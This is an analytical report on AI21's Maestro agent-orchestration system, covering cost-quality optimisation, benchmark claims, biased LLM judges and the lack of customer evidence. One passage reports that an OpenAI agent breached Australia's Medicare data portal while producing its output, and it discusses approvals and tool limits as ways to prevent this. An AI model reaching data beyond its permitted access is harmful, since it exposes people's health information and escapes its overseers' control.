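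AI21 then applied Maestro to longer tasks by using more test-time compute, the computing done while a task runs. AI21's chief product and strategy officer, Or Dagan, described the method in *Elevating long-horizon agentic tasks with orchestrated Test-Time Compute*. Maestro runs several agents and models on software problems from SWE-bench, and a component outside the language model decides which paths get more computing. According to Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), by that month AI21 was also studying how Maestro's LLM judge evaluated solutions to these problems. Evaluating them was harder than scoring tone or a docstring because it required recognising which code would work.

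Later that month, AI21 described Maestro as a framework for optimising agents. Morag, in *Reaching SOTA Without Breaking the Bank*, applied it to research agents, which search many documents and write up what they find. The choices included the models, the agent's set-up, the number of attempts and whether to run a loop of criticism and repair. The cycle of generating, validating and fixing, which had been the core of the product, was now one option among several. According to Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*, which covered the restructuring in May, Maestro learns to predict each configuration's cost and likelihood of success, then runs simulations to find the best combination.

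This process produces a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. A configuration is on the frontier if any other that beats it in one respect is worse in another. If two configurations give equally good answers in the same time and one costs half as much, the more expensive one drops out. The user then chooses from the rest based on whether quality, cost or speed matters most.

*Rethinking Query Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which is independent of AI21, measures such a curve. The experiment sampled 10,000 ways of assigning models and computing systems to the steps of one agent pipeline. The cheapest configuration on the frontier cost $0.01 a run, took 42.5 seconds and scored 0.77 for quality. The highest-quality one scored 0.95 but cost $1.84 and took 125.9 seconds. One in between scored 0.85, cost $0.64 and took 58.9 seconds. Rearranging the steps so that the expensive model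 handled only a small share of cases then matched that 0.85 for $0.44. No assignment of models to the original steps could have achieved this, so the quality of the frontier depends on the range of options the optimizer considers.

These figures also show that high-volume customers gain most from the new emphasis. A bank that runs such a pipeline 300 times a day would pay $552 a day for the best configuration and about $3 for the cheapest. If a single error can cost thousands, the bank has little reason to economise. Goshen argued mostly from this position in 2024 and 2025. A service that runs the pipeline a million times a day would pay roughly $1.8 million a day for the best configuration and $10,000 for the cheapest. The optimizer is more valuable to this service, which may already have a working agent and want to run it for less.

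Finding the frontier is itself expensive, since nine models and four steps already give 6,561 possible assignments. Testing each step separately can mislead, because a strong model at the last step can't make up for a document that a weak model missed at the first. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) therefore presents an open-source optimizer that tests whole combinations. The best of its ten search methods found near-optimal combinations while cutting the cost of testing by 62–76% compared with trying them all. AgentOpt needs a set of evaluation tasks with known right answers.

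AI21's product page mentions "offline simulations" of a customer's data, but AI21 has not published its search method, how accurate its predictions are on new tasks, or how many labelled examples a customer has to provide. The number of examples required could decide whether the product is practical for underwriting or compliance, where experts have to write the correct answers and the outcome of a loan may not be known for years.

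AI21 also has much larger competitors for this version of the product. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (November 2026) reported that Microsoft had added an agent optimizer, still in preview, to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The optimizer uses records of an agent's real use, experts' comments and test results to propose and rank changes to the agent's instructions, skills and model.

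## How well the planning and checking work

AI21 Labs published its first figures for Maestro on launch day, 10 March 2025, in the press release *AI21 Introduces Maestro, the World's First AI Planning and Orchestration System*. The company claimed that Maestro raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by "up to 50%" on complex tasks with several requirements, and that reasoning models such as o3-mini passed 95% with Maestro's help. These figures are for instruction-following accuracy, or how often a model does what the request specifies, but the company did not name the test in the release.

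SiliconANGLE attributed the figures to AI21's internal tests. It also described the 95% as the share of prompts that models like o3-mini answer correctly, which is a larger claim.

### What "up to 50%" could mean

The clearest launch figure comes from IFEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions that software can check. With Maestro, GPT-4o's score rose from about 85% to 91.9%, according to AI21 figures in Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro*. The test has about 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction, according to LLM Stats' *IFEval*. Examples from the news site AI-Radar include writing at least a set number of words, answering entirely in lowercase and avoiding the word "however".

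That is a rise of 7 percentage points, or 8% in relative terms. Failures fell by 46%, from 15 in 100 to about 8. All three figures come from the same 35 or so prompts out of 500.

Accuracy that starts at 85% cannot rise by 50%, because the result would be 127.5%. The launch claim must therefore refer either to avoided errors or to a harder test on which the models started lower. That test could be "requirement satisfaction", an internal dataset AI21 built from customer data. Belfer showed gains on this dataset and IFEval in the 2025 talk published by AI Engineer. A rise from 60% to 90% on the internal dataset, for example, would be a 50% improvement, but AI21 did not link the claim to either test.

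The IFEval gain of 7 points on 500 prompts is more than three standard errors, which is too large to be luck. But the test suits Maestro unusually well, because software marks the answers and Maestro can run much the same checks while it works. With a perfect check and one independent retry, GPT-4o would have gone from 85% to about 98%. Maestro raised it to 91.9%, so it must have missed some failures, failed to repair some it caught, or both. Belfer also acknowledged that Maestro took more time and money than the single model call he compared it with.

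Models have since overtaken this result on their own. LLM Stats lists Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, at 95%. Some of that progress may reflect familiarity with the kinds of instruction IFEval uses. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists a best score of 83.3% on a newer test with 58 less familiar constraints, so models still make errors that a checking system could fix.

### From following instructions to finishing work

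An IFEval task ends after one reply and doesn't require the model to find a document, use a tool or get a fact right. A credit report on the wrong company could get full marks if it had the requested number of words. A company's workflow depends on finding documents, using tools and getting facts right, as well as on the format of the result.

FRAMES, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents, comes closer. Learn Prompting reported that Maestro answered 75% of them correctly, compared with 69% for OpenAI's Assistants API and 59% for a ReAct agent built with the LlamaIndex toolkit. This is the more useful of the launch results because it compares Maestro with other systems that search in several steps. By October 2025, seven months after the launch, Wizwand's *Multi-step Reasoning and Factuality on FRAMES (Pass@1)* listed an agent running OpenAI's o3 at 84% and Tongyi DeepResearch,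 a specialised research agent, at 90.6%. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but both agents beat Maestro's score by more than Maestro had beaten the Assistants API's.

AI21 returned to research tasks in April 2026. Morag applied Maestro to BrowseComp-Plus, which tests whether an agent retrieves the right documents and combines them properly, and to Deep Research Bench, which tests long reports. The post's title claims state-of-the-art results without the usual expense. Maestro searches through many configurations, so the claim depends on whether the tasks used to choose a configuration were separate from those used to score it. Suppose twenty configurations are all 60% accurate and each is tried on its own 100 tasks. The best of them will score about 69% by luck, but a customer who chose it would still get 60% accuracy in use.

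### The coding experiment

In 2026 AI21 ran a harder test of Maestro on long tasks, using software repair problems from SWE-rebench. This benchmark keeps adding new real problems because models may have seen the fixed set in SWE-bench during training. A plain agent running GPT-5.2 solved 53.8% of the problems. Adding the same extra steps in two different orders raised that to 57.7% and 59.7%. With generated tests as well, the system solved 60.9%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 56.2% at a similar cost.

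The best version thus scored 7.1 points higher than the plain agent. The two orderings contain the same steps, so the 2-point difference between them would be evidence that planning matters in its own right. But a small benchmark measures a difference of that size poorly. The January 2026 set had 48 problems (AI-Radar, 2026), so one problem is worth about 2 points.

Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists standard errors of about 1 to 2 points for most models. These more likely describe how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same problems, because the error from which problems were in the set would be 6 or 7 points for 48 problems. GPT-5.2, at its medium setting, scored 51.0% on the January set and 64.4% on the next one, which AI Productivity describes as covering problems from January and February. That 13.4-point rise is nearly twice the 7-point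 gain AI21 reported, though it isn't all due to the problems, since the organisers had also relaxed a limit on the number of steps. Comparing systems on identical problems removes much of this variation, and makes the 7-point gain more believable than the 2-point one.

The comparison with Claude Code is fairer on cost, but Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models, so the result compares whole products and can't isolate the value of AI21's orchestration. Nebius, which built the benchmark and described how it works in *Behind SWE-rebench*, is now AI21's commercial partner. This leaves little room for favouritism, since each project's own tests decide whether a repair works.

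### Independent evidence on extra attempts

Researchers outside AI21 have found gains of a similar size. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each problem 16 times. A model summarized each attempt and compared the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four were left. The agent then made 16 new attempts, given those four summaries, and a second round of paired comparisons chose the answer. The model had no access to the tests used to grade the answer.

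Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 46.9% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Comparing summaries worked better than comparing full records of the attempts, which were long and full of irrelevant detail. These results support Goshen's view that the design of the software around a model matters. But the method needs 32 full attempts, 32 summaries and 216 comparisons for every problem, while the plain agent needs one attempt. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses earlier attempts, and it cost up to 17.4% less than repeated attempts from scratch while solving more problems.

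Some of the benefit in all these experiments may come simply from spending more. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in March 2026 that tests with modest limits on computing understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. A fair test of a planner would give the plain agent the same budget to spend in its own way.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to tell which of several attempts succeeded. Their model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. At least one of 26 attempts was right for 64.4% of the problems, which is the score a perfect checker would have reached. A checker that wrote and ran tests reached 43.7%, and a language model trained to recognise good attempts reached 42.8%. Both soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew.

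The two checkers failed for different reasons. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct repairs from the incorrect ones, and a few tests passed wrong repairs while failing right ones. The model-based checker could separate candidates more finely, but it relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. In one failed attempt, it gave great weight to the agent's remark that the fix worked. Jain and colleagues raised the score to 51.0% by using the model to make a shortlist and the tests to rank it. More testing was also a better use of money than more attempts. Increasing the attempts from 16 to 21 raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test-writing raised it to 49.3%. AI21 also gained from generated tests, but only by 1.2 points.

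The table puts these results on one scale, the share of the original failures that the added work removed.

| System | Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Maestro | IFEval | 85% | 91.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 with AI21's added steps and tests | SWE-rebench | 53.8% | 60.9% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with two rounds of attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 70.9% | 77.6% | 23% |
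| Claude Opus 4.5 with two rounds of attempts | Terminal-Bench | 46.9% | 59.1% | 23% |
| R2E-Gym's model with both checkers | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 51.0% | 25% |

Checking removed nearly half of the failures when software could test each instruction directly, and a quarter or less when the system had to judge whether code worked. For a ten-step task with 90% accuracy per step, removing 46% of failures at each step would raise the chance of finishing correctly from 35% to 57%, while removing 15% to 25% would raise it only to between 41% and 46%. The experiments measured whole tasks, so applying their results to single steps is a guess, but it gives an idea of how far current methods are from the reliability a bank would want.

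### Judges that prefer tidy answers

AI21 found a similar weakness in its own checker. Avraham's April 2026 post, *All that glitters*, examined the LLM judge that Maestro used to choose between repairs on SWE-bench. The judge preferred short, clean, narrowly focused solutions that looked like the official ones over less polished solutions that worked. AI21 first suspected that the model's training data included the official solutions, but the preference persisted on newer problems. More detailed instructions to put correctness and completeness ahead of neatness reduced the bias.

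AI21 deserves credit for publishing this finding. It is awkward for a product sold for its validation, because a customer without a set of known right answers would have had trouble noticing the problem. Avraham's remedy also depended on knowing what to look for, and a judge of loan assessments may have biases that nobody has tested for yet.

Judges can also be too lenient. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 language models assessed feedback that the models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If a system's outputs are right 90% of the time, and a judge passes 96% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, an output that passes is 92% likely to be right, 2 points more than before the check. Maestro's narrower judges may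 well do better, and AI21 could show whether they do by publishing how many known errors they catch.

### Conditions nobody stated

A validator can only score the requirements people give it, and they leave many out. Software maintainers, for example, care about more than whether code passes its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed fixes by five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. According to The Decoder, they would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The Decoder also noted that the models were older than the best then available.

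An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), found a wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% (±19 points) of its tasks, but none of the fixes METR reviewed by hand was ready to use without changes. The coding scores in the table are also based on tests, so maintainers would probably accept less of the work than each score suggests.

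AI21 itself argued in April 2026, in a post summarised by Plushcap, that people struggle to say what they want from an AI system and often give vague requirements. It proposed that experienced builders draw out the real requirements by questioning users and working through mock scenarios. This is sensible, but it requires some of the skilled labour that Maestro was meant to save.

Harmful actions that an agent takes while producing an acceptable result are even harder to catch. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Maestro was not involved, but the case shows the limits of checking an output, because a score for whatever the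 agent produced would not have reflected how it got its information.

Maestro's execution trace could help someone find an intrusion afterwards, but by then the agent would already have entered the portal. Preventing an intrusion requires limiting what the agent can reach or having a person approve sensitive steps beforehand. Maestro's list of permitted tools offers some of this control if the tools themselves are restricted.

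### Evidence from customers

None of the benchmarks shows how Maestro performs in a company, and customers have said little about it publicly. In the launch release, Avishai Abrahami, the chief executive of Wix, said Maestro "could be a key factor" in developing trustworthy AI applications. Elad Tsur of the insurance-software firm Applied Systems called it "a promising step". Both were speaking on the day AI21 opened early access, so they were stating expectations rather than reporting results.

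Eight months later, the technology analyst Patience (2025) wrote in *AI21 Labs Aims to Fix AI Agents' Unreliability with Maestro* that AI21 had secured significant customer references, without giving outcomes. AI21's product page lists loan processing, compliance monitoring and contract review among Maestro's uses, but gives no error rates for them. Neither AI21 nor any customer appears to have published an error rate, a measured saving or a comparison with the system that Maestro replaced.

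The 2026 agreements with Nebius and Wix don't show how often the system's output is wrong. A company may buy a product because it is cheaper to run, comes with engineers, or did well in a trial. The Nebius agreement is especially weak evidence of reliability, because Nebius was reportedly interested in AI21's staff.

Useful evidence would not take much work to collect. If experts at Goshen's financial institution checked 300 randomly chosen reports that Maestro had passed and found no errors, the institution could be 95% confident that the error rate among passed reports was below about 1%. Running the same requests several times would also show how consistent Maestro is. On its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, Princeton HAL treats consistency across repeated runs as part of reliability, alongside whether the answers are correct.
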